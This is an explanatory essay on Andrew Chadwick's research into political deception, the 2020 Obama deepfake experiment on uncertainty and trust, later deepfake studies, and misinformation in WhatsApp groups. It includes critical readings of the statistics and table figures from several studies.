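# Andrew Chadwick on generative AI, political misinformation and online trust

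## Who Andrew Chadwick is and the ideas behind his research

Andrew Chadwick is professor of political communication at Loughborough University in England and director of its Online Civic Culture Centre. He studies the role of the internet and digital media in political power, and since 2016 he has written mostly about false and misleading information online. In 2020, he and Cristian Vaccari, another scholar of political communication, published an early experiment on political deepfakes. Most of his research since then concerns misinformation regardless of whether people or machines produced it, so it relates to AI only indirectly.

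According to his website, Chadwick wrote his doctorate at the London School of Economics on British movements for democratic reform in the early twentieth century, and turned to the internet afterwards. He taught at Royal Holloway, University of London, from 2001, moved to Loughborough in 2017 and founded the Online Civic Culture Centre there in February 2018. According to the centre, its researchers come from communication, information science, social psychology and sociology. "Online civic culture" means the shared norms that govern how people treat information and one another online. Chadwick's interest in those norms helps explain why he so often studies the habits people form after seeing many false stories, rather than the effect of a single one.

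Vaccari, Chadwick's most frequent co-author, has had a similar career. He taught at Royal Holloway and was a professor at Loughborough before taking his present chair in future governance, public policy and technology at the University of Edinburgh, according to his staff page there, *Professor Cristian Vaccari*. Natalie-Anne Hall, now at Cardiff University, and Brendan Lawson worked with both men on the Everyday Misinformation Project, funded by the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder. The project concerns personal messaging, meaning private or semi-private chat between two people or in groups on apps such as WhatsApp.

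### The basic terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video using patterns learned from training data. Farooq and de Vreese (2025) date the worldwide release of easily accessible generative AI tools to late 2022, more than two years after the deepfake experiment appeared.

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or imagery that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and disinformation*, used the term only for video. The wider definition is more useful now that anyone can fake a voice, but it still excludes a lot of AI-made content, such as a picture of an invented crowd, which may well mislead people.

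Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is false or misleading information spread in order to deceive. In his theoretical writing, Chadwick uses "misinformation" only for the kind spread without intent to deceive. But the same message can then fit both categories. For example, a campaigner may invent a story that a voter believes and forwards to a family chat in good faith, and nobody there can tell what the original intention was.

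### From the media system to deception

Chadwick is best known for the idea of the hybrid media system, the subject of a book he published in 2013 and revised in 2017. He argues that newspapers, broadcasters, social media, forums and private chat form one system, in which each draws material and attention from the others, and that politicians gain power by working across them. Carrigan (2020), in *Andrew Chadwick on Donald Trump’s social media engagement advantage*, quotes the book on the 2016 US presidential election. From January to early November of that year, Trump's Facebook posts drew 208.1 million likes, comments and shares, against 72 million for Hillary Clinton's. Journalists treated such numbers as a measure of public interest and covered Trump accordingly, and their coverage helped create that interest. False claims can also spread from social media into news coverage, so a count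 of the people who saw a claim where it started may miss most of its audience.

However, people do not necessarily believe the falsehoods that reach them, and Chadwick took up the question of belief with his Loughborough colleague James Stanyer. *Deception as a Bridging Concept in the Study of Disinformation* (Chadwick and Stanyer, 2021), published in the first 2022 issue of *Communication Theory*, starts from a split in earlier research. Scholars of propaganda had described senders and their messages in detail, but tended to infer the effect on audiences from the content. Scholars of misperceptions (factual beliefs that clear evidence and expert opinion do not support) had measured what people believe and which mental biases lead them to believe it, but paid little attention to who had supplied the falsehood, or why.

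Chadwick and Stanyer propose deception as the concept that joins the two. By their definition, deception happens when an identifiable actor sets out to mislead and somebody's attitudes or behaviour then change in the way the actor intended. This excludes attempts that fool nobody and false beliefs that come from honest mistakes. People can also deceive without lying, by making misleading but true statements, leaving things out or changing the subject, and bald-faced lies are comparatively rare. The "bridge" of the title connects intentions to outcomes through information. It also connects disciplines, because the article brings findings from psychology, economics and other fields into communication research.

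Chadwick and Stanyer insist on connecting the sender's intent to the receiver's false belief because they are concerned with power. Researchers can't tell from counting false posts alone whether the posts changed anything, or from surveying false beliefs alone whether anybody benefited from planting them. Tracing the whole chain makes it possible to hold someone to account, and to discover that what looks like innocent misinformation began as a deliberate campaign. Researchers who study misperceptions could reasonably reply that a false belief about a vaccine does the same damage whoever started it, and that a doctor can correct it without knowing who did. That seems right for correcting beliefs, but it is less satisfactory for a regulator or an election authority, which has to decide whom to act against.

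The article ends with a list of ten parts of deception and, by the authors' count, 57 indicators that researchers might look for.

| Part of deception | Some of the indicators |
|---|---|
| Attributes and actions of the deceiver | Selective omission; mixing true and false information; covert organisation |
| Design of media technology | Displays of popularity; automated repetition; hijacked ranking algorithms |
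| Attributes and actions of the deceived | Assuming that others are honest; motivated reasoning; social isolation |
| Interactions between deceiver and deceived | Strategic ambiguity; diversion; repetition |
| Timing | Suppressing evidence; false urgency; flooding people with information |
| Credibility of source and message | Imitating the look of news; endorsements; hoaxes aimed at journalists |
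| Role of false beliefs in attitudes and behaviour | Anger; cynicism; apathy |
| Distorted political preferences | Hostility between political camps; false equivalence |
| Harm to the interests of the deceived | Effects on voting; damage to health or finances |
| Deception as an accepted norm | Less giving of reasons and checking of evidence |

This is more a checklist than a model, because Chadwick and Stanyer do not rank the parts or estimate how much each one matters. They explain some of the mechanisms using other people's experiments, few of which involved AI. Most people have a "truth default", meaning they assume that others are honest, which is usually sensible but leaves them open to the occasional determined deceiver. Repetition makes a claim easier to process, and people tend to mistake that ease for truth. Less obviously, more trusting people are more vigilant in uncertain situations,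 apparently because they deal with many others and learn to notice warning signs. Socially isolated people get less of that practice.

One example that Chadwick has used more than once does not involve AI. During the 2019 UK general election campaign, Conservative leader Boris Johnson repeatedly promised that the government would build 40 new hospitals by 2030. In *Breaking Democracy*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, Chadwick (2022) critiques the promise using reporting by the *Guardian* and BBC News.

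The message combined true and misleading information. A building programme did exist, but at the time of the campaign there was money for only six hospitals. BBC reporters later found that only three entirely new hospitals were due before 2030, and that work on two of them had started before Johnson made the pledge. The strongest evidence of intent is a health department document from August 2021, in which the department told hospital managers that "new hospital" included new wings and major refurbishments, and instructed them always to use the phrase. Timing also matters, because some of the potentially misleading information emerged only two years after the vote, when the BBC questioned the government and the hospital trusts.

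The example illustrates the technique well but doesn't establish the outcome. To call the pledge deception under his own definition, Chadwick would need evidence, such as a survey, that the pledge led voters to believe in 40 entirely new hospitals. He offers none. The document also dates from some twenty months after the campaign, which makes it weak evidence of what Johnson intended in 2019.

Elsewhere in the lecture Chadwick applies a less demanding standard for deception. He describes the online campaign of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed operation that ran fake social media accounts, as having all the elements of deception. The outcome he cites is that 31 million US Facebook users shared the agency's posts between 2015 and 2017. Sharing is a behaviour the agency wanted, so the case fits the wording of the definition. But Chadwick and Stanyer also write that deception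 requires the adoption of false beliefs, which the number of shares cannot establish.

The requirement for an identifiable actor may be even harder to meet. Chadwick and Stanyer themselves describe deception as radically decentralised, citing the QAnon conspiracy theory as an example. When thousands of people have added to a story, it is not clear whose intention a researcher should look for. Anonymous AI-made fakes raise the same difficulty. In the lecture, Chadwick widens "actor" to "entity" and allows that an automated fake account can have intentions, though it seems more natural to look for the intentions of the person who programmed it.

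### Three harms of a political fake

Suppose an anonymous account posts a faked recording of a candidate promising to close the local hospital. One listener believes it, another can't tell whether it is real, and a third spots the fake immediately and concludes that news on social media is not worth trusting. The recording has done some harm in every case, though only the first listener holds a false belief about the candidate.

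Researchers need different questions to measure these harms. They can ask whether the candidate made the promise, and treat a "yes" as belief and an "I don't know" as uncertainty. They need a separate question to measure trust in news. In the deepfake experiment, Vaccari and Chadwick call the "yes" answer deception. This use of the word is narrower than in the later theory because it covers the effect on the viewer but not the intent of the video's maker.

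Belief in a fake, uncertainty about it and lower trust in news each need their own evidence, because one can rise while another stays the same or falls. Nobody can answer both "yes" and "I don't know" to the same question, so a more convincing fake might increase belief and reduce uncertainty. Researchers who counted only believers could find almost none and conclude that the fake was harmless, even if it had confused half the audience. Confusion also does not have to lower trust in news, since an unsure listener might check with a broadcaster and end up trusting that broadcaster more.

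Trust can also fall without anyone encountering a fake. Chadwick suggested in the Gresham lecture that news coverage of Russian disinformation had probably reached more people than the disinformation deceived, and that the coverage could lead people to distrust elections. He published a study of that possibility with Andrew Ross and Vaccari later the same year. A research review from the US Social Science Research Council describes a related danger, which the legal scholars Chesney and Citron named the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake because the public knows that deepfakes exist. Neither effect would show up in an experiment that shows people a fake and asks whether they believe it.

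Vaccari and Chadwick think the harms reinforce one another. Their 2020 *Washington Post* article, *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, describes a spiral in which fabricated content creates uncertainty, which leads to distrust and then cynicism, and cynical people take less care over what they share. The sequence is plausible, but each step is a separate causal claim that needs its own evidence. Chadwick (2020) says in *New article* that the newspaper's editors changed the headline just before publication without asking, and that it somewhat misrepresents the findings. He does not explain how, but the experiment measured trust in news on social media, while the headline refers to all news media.

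Uncertainty also doesn't quite fit the theory. Since 2019, Chadwick has written about a "culture of indeterminacy", in which people find it increasingly hard to tell truth from falsehood and may withdraw from public life as a result. Chadwick and Stanyer list it among the consequences of false beliefs. But a fake can leave people unsure what to think without first giving them a false belief, and that would presumably be enough for a deceiver who only wants to confuse them.

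### Which of his works deal with AI

Only a handful of Chadwick's publications concern AI-made content, judging by the list on his website in January 2026. The only experiment among them is the 2020 deepfake study, which the *Washington Post* article summarises. In March 2024 he took part in an expert meeting on deepfakes and voting. The Government Office for Science's record of the meeting, *Deepfakes and media literacy* (2025), combines the participants' views, so it doesn't show what Chadwick in particular thinks. In December 2024 he and Loughborough's vice-chancellor published a newspaper commentary, *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation* (Jennings and Chadwick, 2024). They discuss that year's elections and argue that AI-generated text, still images and audio could matter more than deepfake video, but they report no experiment. They rely on investigations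 by journalists and campaigners for their account of influence operations (coordinated attempts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them) in the 2024 UK general election, at least one of which commonly used AI-made images.

The rest of his research deals with misinformation of any origin. It includes the theory of deception, articles on how people share and believe news (one of them, by Vaccari, Chadwick and Kaiser, on the 2019 UK general election), and research on Covid-19 vaccine hesitancy with a large team at Oxford. It also includes all the messaging studies from 2022 to 2025, the last of which is an experiment by Vaccari, Chadwick, Hall and Lawson on false messages that borrow the name of a reputable source. His policy work is equally general. He co-wrote a 2024 white paper that influenced a 2026 Welsh law on candidates who deliberately make false statements in election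 campaigns. The offence the law provides for depends on the candidate's statement, not on the technology behind it.

Chadwick's website, as updated in early November 2026, mentions no further experiment on AI-made content, and Vaccari's staff page lists no later one by the two of them. The most recent research publication is Chadwick's 2026 chapter in the book *What is Gone and What Remains in the Research on Digital Engagement*. The chapter surveys some thirty years of theory, and its abstract does not mention AI.

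## The deepfake experiment and what it shows about trust

Vaccari and Chadwick based their experiment on an already famous deepfake that the news site BuzzFeed published in April 2018. In the video, Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Halfway through, a split screen reveals that the actor and director Jordan Peele is imitating Obama's voice, and that AI has matched Obama's face to Peele's expressions. BuzzFeed intended the video as a warning about deepfakes, but without the reveal it is deceptive.

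Something similar happened in India the same month, without AI. Someone cut the ending from a Pakistani public-information film about child abduction, so that a staged kidnapping looked like security footage of a real one. The clip spread on WhatsApp and set off eight weeks of mob violence in which at least nine people died. Vaccari and Chadwick wanted to know what effect a deepfake would have if it were cut in the same way.

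### Three cuts of one video

The polling company Opinium recruited 2,005 British adults, a sample that resembled the population quite closely in gender, age and education. The participants first answered questions about themselves, their politics and their use of social media, including how much they trusted the news they saw there. Vaccari and Chadwick then randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the video.

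The 4-second clip shows only the fake Obama calling Trump "a total and complete dipshit". The 26-second clip opens with the fake Obama saying that enemies can now make anyone appear to say anything, which may have tipped off some viewers, and ends with the same insult. The full video lasts 70 seconds and includes the reveal.

Everyone then answered the question "Did Barack Obama ever call Donald Trump a 'dipshit'?" Vaccari and Chadwick counted "yes" as deception and "I don't know" as uncertainty. Finally, they asked how much people trusted political news and information on social media.

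They hypothesized that, compared with the full video, the two deceptive clips would lead more people to believe the insult and leave more people uncertain about it. They expected this uncertainty to lower trust in news on social media, and did not expect the clips to affect trust in any other way.

| Version | Viewers | "Yes" (deception) | "I don't know" (uncertainty) | "No" (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
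| 4-second clip | 653 | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26-second clip | 683 | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video with reveal | 669 | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

The experiment did not support the first hypothesis, since belief in the insult was slightly higher among people who had watched the reveal, though differences this small could easily be chance. It did support the second. About 36% of the people who saw a deceptive clip were unsure, against 27.5% of those who saw the full video, a gap very unlikely to be chance. The longer clip did not differ significantly from the shorter one.

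The clips may have deceived some viewers, but the experiment cannot show how many. It had no control group of people who saw no deepfake, so there is no way to tell how many would have answered "yes" anyway. About one in six of the people who had just watched Peele explain the trick still said "yes". Some of them may have missed the point, but others may have thought that Obama had probably used the word in private at some time. Vaccari and Chadwick put "ever" in the question so that people would report what they believed and not just recall the clip. They concede that this wording may have produced extra "I don't know" answers, because nobody can know everything Obama has said in private, but argue that this would have happened equally in all three groups. If so, the groups can still be compared, but the percentages themselves may be distorted.

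Without a control group, it is also hard to say what caused the gap in uncertainty. The deceptive clips may have created doubt, or the reveal may have removed doubt that people would have had anyway. Vaccari and Chadwick correctly answer that their hypotheses concerned only the difference between the deceptive and educational versions. But the experiment is at least as good evidence that an explanation reduces uncertainty as it is that deepfakes cause it.

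The insult was also an unlikely thing for Obama to say in public. Vaccari and Chadwick chose it as a demanding test of belief, and they acknowledge that a subtler message might have fooled more people. The insult's implausibility could also have affected uncertainty, since viewers have good reason to doubt a recording of Obama, who is known for his composure, swearing at a sitting president.

### From uncertainty to trust

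The third hypothesis is the one that made the study influential, and it depends on some arithmetic. Vaccari and Chadwick estimated an indirect effect, the part of the video's effect on trust that runs through uncertainty. This takes two numbers, which they calculated from the 1,763 respondents with usable answers:

1. Watching a deceptive clip instead of the full video raised the probability of being uncertain by 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points.
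2. Uncertain people scored 0.175 lower on trust in news on social media than everyone else, after adjustment for their earlier trust and for which version they saw.

The indirect effect of watching a deceptive clip on trust, through uncertainty, is 0.085 × −0.175 ≈ −0.015. If 1,000 people watch one, about 85 more will be unsure than if they had watched the full video. If uncertainty lowers the trust of each of those 85 by 0.175, the average across all 1,000 falls by about 0.015. Vaccari and Chadwick treat the hypothesis as confirmed because the 95% confidence interval, −0.026 to −0.007, excludes zero.

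Respondents could say that they trusted such news "not at all", "a little", "somewhat" or "a great deal", and these answers appear to have been scored from 0 to 3. The scale cannot have run from 0 to 1, because the published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.67, and answers between 0 and 1 cannot have one above 0.5. The average scores after the videos were around 0.7, which puts the average respondent between no trust and a little trust. The indirect effect of 0.015 is about half of one per cent of the scale.

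The direct effect, meaning any influence of the clips on trust that does not run through uncertainty, was 0.005 with a standard error of 0.034, so it was indistinguishable from zero. Vaccari and Chadwick do not add the two effects together in the article, but the sum is simple to work out:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect ≈ 0.005 − 0.015 = −0.010

If the standard error of this total is close to that of the direct effect, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.08 to +0.06. So people who watched a deceptive clip had about the same trust in news on social media as people who watched the full video. The average scores, given in a footnote in the article, also did not differ significantly (p = 0.627). They were 0.673 for the 4-second clip, 0.711 for the 26-second clip and 0.707 for the full video.

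This does not refute the third hypothesis, because a real drop of 0.015 would be much too small to detect in the group averages of a sample this size. But it means the evidence for lower trust comes almost entirely from the gap of 0.175 between uncertain people and everyone else. That gap is a correlation, since Vaccari and Chadwick could randomise which video people saw but not who became uncertain.

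People who answer "I don't know" may differ from others in many ways that also affect trust, such as their interest in politics or their general caution. Vaccari and Chadwick reply that they adjusted for trust before the video, and that this earlier trust was unrelated to uncertainty. Those are reasonable precautions, but their whole model, including earlier trust, accounts for only 7.5% of the variation in later trust, which leaves plenty of room for other causes. The comparison group is also mixed, because about a quarter of the people who were not uncertain had answered "yes". People who believe a social media clip may well trust social media more to begin with.

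Vaccari and Chadwick also discuss the problem of using a variable they measured after people saw the video. They argue that their design meets a condition from the methodological literature because the choice of video changed uncertainty but not trust. This defence is awkward, since they also state that watching deceptive deepfakes reduces trust.

If the videos affect trust only through uncertainty, we can estimate the effect of uncertainty from the random assignment alone by dividing the total effect by the extra uncertainty. This gives −0.010 ÷ 0.085 ≈ −0.12, with a margin of error of about 0.8 in either direction. That margin is so wide on a scale only 3 points long that the estimate provides almost no information.

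The evidence that deepfakes lower trust is therefore much weaker than the evidence that people who see an unexplained deepfake are less sure what is true. Chadwick advised readers to ignore the *Washington Post* headline and read the article. But the article, which Good Authority has republished, predicts that deepfakes will probably spread distrust of all news on social media. The experiment could not establish that because, as Vaccari and Chadwick point out, it tested one deepfake at one moment, in a survey, without the friends, algorithms and competing messages that surround a real post.

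Even a real fall in trust would not necessarily be bad. Vaccari and Chadwick distinguish scepticism, in which people question where information comes from but still value accurate reporting, from cynicism, in which they stop caring. In the *Post* article they add that declining trust may be a rational response to the disinformation scandals of recent years. A single question about trust cannot separate scepticism from cynicism. Researchers would need to measure discernment, the difference between people's ratings of true and false messages.

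### Are newer fakes more convincing?

Later research complicates the finding that the deepfake did not increase belief. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, two US experiments in autumn 2020, with 5,724 respondents, found little evidence that deepfake video is uniquely able to fool voters. However, the deepfakes made attitudes towards the politician more negative, about as much as other fake news and attack advertisements did.

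Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, avoided two of the problems with the Obama clip. They made their own deepfakes, so nobody could have seen them before, and they included a control video in two of their three experiments. In the second experiment, 275 Americans watched a fictional local official apparently admit to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was −0.29 for the control version, in which background noise covered the incriminating words, 2.14 for the deepfake, and 2.18 for a genuine recording of the same script. With a warning that the video was a deepfake, the average fell to 0.62, still significantly above the control.

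For the third experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky used generative AI to create a whole video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. British participants who first read a warning that it was a deepfake still leaned towards believing the confession, averaging 1.04 on the same scale. People who watched the real version without a warning averaged 2.00. The warning did not fully convince everyone who read it. They averaged only 0.76 when asked whether the video was a deepfake, again on a scale from −3 to +3. But Clark and Lewandowsky report that deepfakes also influenced people who said they believed the warning.

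The 2020 study set viewers a very different task, which may be why its results seem to conflict with these. Viewers knew a lot about Obama but nothing about the fictional official, whose guilt they had to judge in an invented story where the video was almost the only evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this framing may explain part of the effect. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each. Still, the experiments suggest that the lack of deception in 2020 may owe a lot to the choice of speaker and insult, and should not be taken as a general property of deepfakes.

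The technology has improved too. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed about 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second videos of someone speaking. The participants recognised 52.6% of the clips from seven recent video generators as fake, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% for two sets made with other deepfake methods. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real videos. They spotted only 25.2% of the fakes from one generator that animates a still from genuine footage, which is about how often they wrongly called real videos fake. The study tested whether people could recognise AI-made video, not whether they believed what the speaker said, and a viewer can take a video for real and still doubt a claim made in it.

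Chadwick took part in a deepfake demonstration at the Cheltenham Science Festival in 2024. A panel on deepfakes included an AI ethics adviser called "Eleanor Morgan", who was herself a deepfake. The panellists and organisers had spent months creating and scripting her, and revealed this only at the end. Chadwick recalls that she fooled "quite a substantial section of the audience", but he gives no count and reports no comparison group. The festival had also introduced her as an expert, which gave the audience good reason to accept her, so the result may reflect trust in the festival as much as the AI. The demonstration does show that a prepared deepfake can pass as a real person in front of an audience that has come to hear about deepfakes, which the 2020 experiment did not test.

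### Do fakes and warnings spread distrust?

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) looked more directly at whether people's doubts extend to genuine material. They ran two experiments on American volunteers for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the original recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some people in each half first read a short warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

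On a 7-point scale, the warning raised people's belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording, so it did not help them tell fake from real. The second experiment used only a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican politician Mitt Romney promising to protect abortion rights. Among 1,925 people who knew his party, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also made them 14.1 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had once supported access to abortion.

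Ternovski and colleagues see their first experiment as consistent with the 2020 finding on uncertainty, because people who watched the deepfake with a warning moved closer to the middle of the scale. With the Romney clip, however, the share in the middle fell and outright disbelief grew. The findings also conflict somewhat with the effect of BuzzFeed's full video, an educational message that reduced uncertainty. This is probably because Peele's reveal tells viewers that one particular clip is fake, whereas a general warning gives them a reason to doubt but no way to resolve it. Vaccari and Chadwick did not then show their respondents a genuine video, so they would not have noticed if the reveal also made people doubt real ones.

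Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, found such a side effect. They showed 951 people in Germany either real or fake media as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video, and took measurements before and after telling the deepfake group that they had seen a fake. Learning this made the group find audio-visual media in general less credible, whatever the format. People who saw real media showed no such drop, but they also became less confident that they could tell real from fake.

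This finding may be compatible with the 2020 result because the two studies made different comparisons. Vaccari and Chadwick found that people who saw the reveal were less uncertain, and no less trusting, than people who had seen the same fake without an explanation. Weikmann and colleagues measured changes in the same people over time. Learning that a video is fake could settle doubts about that video and still leave people warier of media than they were before.

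Current AI video seems to have a similar effect even when it is clearly labelled. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) divided 100 people into a group that first watched labelled AI-generated videos and a control group that watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos. The people who had started with AI video reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, and less confidence in their judgements. This supports the idea that AI-made content makes people less certain about other content too, and the experiment had the kind of control group that the 2020 study lacked. However, it was small and did not measure trust in news.

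The strongest challenge to the idea that uncertainty leads to distrust comes from a study of news articles about AI, rather than AI-made content. In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) expected alarming coverage of generative AI to make people uncertain and so lead them to seek reliable information from professional journalism. Neither happened among their 658 Dutch participants, and trust in journalism fell among those who read negative articles. Trust can therefore fall without the uncertainty central to Vaccari and Chadwick's explanation, at least when people read warnings about AI rather than see a fake.

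### How a government meeting used the finding

According to the Government Office for Science notes of the March 2024 meeting that Chadwick attended, the participants saw no clear evidence that deepfakes, or misinformation and disinformation more broadly, have significant effects on how people vote. They were more confident that public awareness of deepfakes can cause confusion, uncertainty and a lack of trust in institutions, especially the media and government. The notes cite the 2020 experiment and the one by Weikmann and colleagues on this point.

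The 2020 experiment is poor support for that statement. Vaccari and Chadwick asked about trust in news on social media, which is not an institution in the way that a government or a broadcaster is. They did not measure trust in government or isolate awareness of deepfakes. The participants who watched the full video learned the most about deepfakes and were the least uncertain of the three groups. Weikmann and colleagues provide better evidence about the media, but they tested the experience of being fooled, which is more than knowing that deepfakes exist. The warnings that Ternovski and colleagues used and the articles in the Dutch experiment are closer to what the notes describe, but those two studies measured trust in political video and in journalism, not in government.

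## Interviews and an experiment on false news in messaging apps

None of Chadwick's studies of personal messaging tested AI-made content, but they are relevant because they show how people judge and share false material, however it was made. Someone who receives a deepfake in a family chat may be as reluctant to argue with relatives as someone who receives a typed rumour.

### Correction without moderators

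More than 60% of UK adults regularly use WhatsApp, according to Chadwick's *Misinformation Rules!?*, a summary of one of the project's articles. The app uses end-to-end encryption, so only the people in a chat can read its messages. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, therefore can't remove a false message, show it to fewer people or attach a fact-check, as a public social network can with a post. Outside fact-checkers have no public archive to search, so any correction has to come from someone in the chat. A forwarded message also arrives without the name of the person who first posted it.

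To find out whether people do so, the project team interviewed 102 members of the British public who used messaging apps at least a few times a week. Opinium recruited them in London, the East Midlands and the North East of England. The participants roughly reflected the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, but were more educated on average. The first interviews took place on Zoom between April and November 2021 and lasted a little over an hour on average. Malhotra, Hall and colleagues report in *Unpacking credibility evaluation on digital media* that 80 participants returned for a second interview. Before it, they could upload examples of misinformation through a smartphone app.

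The researchers did not join anyone's chats, partly because people expect privacy there. They learned about the conversations only from what participants remembered and chose to tell them. The interviews took place during the pandemic, so many of the stories were about vaccines.

### Why people let falsehoods pass

The main finding was that people avoid conflict. One woman, whom the researchers call Bella, belonged to a WhatsApp group of about 30 parents from her children's school. When a member posted something strongly anti-vaccine, nobody replied, and then somebody changed the subject. Bella called this cowardly, but she did not want to challenge the post in front of the other parents, most of whose views she didn't know.

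Closer relationships did not necessarily make it easier to object. Jenny, a retired woman in London, enjoyed the photos of her grandchildren in a family group where her nieces and nephews kept posting conspiracy theories about 5G mobile phone technology. She stopped reading the links and said nothing. The researchers point out that her silence could look like acceptance to others, who might then feel freer to pass the claims on.

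Confrontation could also shut down discussion. When Georgios told a friend he was out of his mind for believing that Covid vaccines contained microchips, the friend immediately ended the conversation. They still chat often, but not about vaccines. Lydia had more success when a friend shared what she considered misinformation about Brexit. She and several others discussed it in separate chats, chose some news sources and then replied together in the group, so no one had to object alone. Lydia's account does not show whether the friend changed their mind.

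These interviews are good evidence of why people stay silent, but not of how often they do or how much further a falsehood spreads as a result. The researchers describe the work as exploratory and do not generalise from it to the whole population. They mention a Brazilian study by Rossini and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to correct misinformation on WhatsApp than on public platforms. Both findings could be true, because a person may find it hard to correct a cousin but even harder to correct a stranger in public.

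Some people try to prevent the problem by agreeing on rules for what members may post. Chadwick, Hall and Vaccari studied this practice using the accounts of 33 of the 102 interviewees, all of whom had talked about rules or rulemaking. In small groups of friends or relatives, members tend to trust a message because they trust the sender, and a rule lets them guard against falsehoods without accusing anyone. In larger groups of colleagues or neighbours, a rule can reduce the need for repeated confrontations. But Chadwick describes a "delegation effect" in large groups, where members come to think enforcing the rules is somebody else's job.

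Rules are a sensible idea, especially in a new group, where nobody has yet shared misinformation and could be embarrassed by them. However, the researchers did not compare similar groups with and without rules, so they could not tell whether rules reduce misinformation. Groups that adopt rules may already have unusually careful members.

### Warnings that few people understand

WhatsApp labels some messages "forwarded" or "forwarded many times", which it can do without reading them. According to Meta, the labels should alert people that a message's original source is unknown and prompt them to reconsider its accuracy. In *Beyond Quick Fixes*, a June 2023 report that drew on the project's interviews, Hall, Lawson and colleagues found that people interpreted the labels in many different ways.

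The team then asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people about the labels. In the Everyday Misinformation Project's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024), only about 10% of messaging users understood them as the warning Meta intended. About half could not remember seeing the labels, did not know what they meant or were unsure. The most common misinterpretation was that they marked viral entertainment, such as jokes and videos. About 10% thought they indicated accurate, trustworthy, useful or relevant content.

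Younger people were more likely to misread the labels, while older people were less likely to be familiar with them. The project recommends that warnings state plainly that a message may contain misinformation and make people pause before they continue. The survey supports the first recommendation better than the second, because it measured what people thought the labels meant, not what they did after seeing them, and a label might make some people hesitate even if they can't explain it.

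### False news with a BBC label

People may judge a message of unknown origin by looking for a familiar news brand, but anyone can add a logo. In 2018 a video about the start of a nuclear war between Russia and NATO spread on WhatsApp with BBC branding and a presenter in what looked like a BBC studio. A company had made it with an actor to test its clients' reactions to a disaster, and the viral clips left out the original's disclaimer. The BBC had to deny the story, and the clip circulated again four years later.

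In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) call the deliberate form of this tactic deceptive source misattribution, which means presenting false information as if it came from a reputable source. They tested it on 2,580 UK adults who used WhatsApp at least once a month. Opinium recruited the participants to match the population in gender, age, education, ethnicity and region, and surveyed them between 19 May and 21 June 2023. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

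Each participant imagined that someone had posted a message on WhatsApp and then looked at a realistic picture of it for at least 30 seconds. The message was about either climate change or the new requirement for voters to show identification. The researchers randomly chose whether it was true or false, and whether it carried a BBC News logo, the BBC's web address and a link. They also varied the size of the chat and whether the sender was a relative, a friend or an acquaintance, but the main results did not depend on either.

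Participants then answered six questions on scales from 0 to 4. They rated the message's accuracy from 0 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true"), with 2 meaning "not sure". They also rated how likely they would be to share the message, stay silent, ask the sender for more information, provide more information themselves, or check the message online.

The BBC label raised average credibility from 1.746 to 1.951, a difference of 0.205. (The article's text gives 0.25, which does not match the means in its table.) People who saw the label were also more likely to say they would stay silent and less likely to say they would ask for more information. The label did not significantly affect whether people said they would provide information or check the message. Its apparent effect on sharing was no longer significant after the researchers applied a stricter threshold to account for the number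 of comparisons, which they had not originally planned to do.

These effects are small. The label explained 0.8% of the variation in credibility and at most 1% of the variation in any of the six answers. A rise of 0.205 is equivalent to about one person in five moving up a single step, for example from "not sure" to "probably true". Whether the message was true mattered even less, explaining 0.5% of the variation in credibility, and it had no significant effect on what people said they would do.

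### What the label did to discernment

Vaccari and colleagues included true messages as well as false ones to measure discernment. If they had shown only false news, they couldn't have told whether a participant who rejected it had spotted the falsehood or distrusted everything.

| Average credibility (0–4) | True message | False message | Discernment (true minus false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News label | 2.012 | 1.887 | 0.125 |
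| No source | 1.840 | 1.649 | 0.191 |
| Increase with the label | 0.172 | 0.238 | −0.066 |

The researchers expected the label to help false messages more than true ones and so weaken discernment. Average discernment was 0.066 lower with the label, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance almost half the time if the label had no effect on discernment (p = .468). The experiment therefore did not support the hypothesis.

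The experiment did not rule the hypothesis out either. The article's confidence intervals imply that the true change in discernment could be anything from a gain of about 0.11 to a loss of about 0.24, which would eliminate the little discernment participants showed without the label. The experiment was large enough to detect a modest effect of the label on credibility, but it would have needed many more participants to show reliably whether that effect differed between true and false news.

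Vaccari and colleagues place more weight on comparing responses to false messages with the BBC label and responses to true messages. They write that the two were "statistically indistinguishable" and that people rated the messages as equally credible. However, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. To show that two responses are practically equal, researchers need to decide how small a difference would be trivial and then test whether the data exclude anything larger. The article doesn't report such a test.

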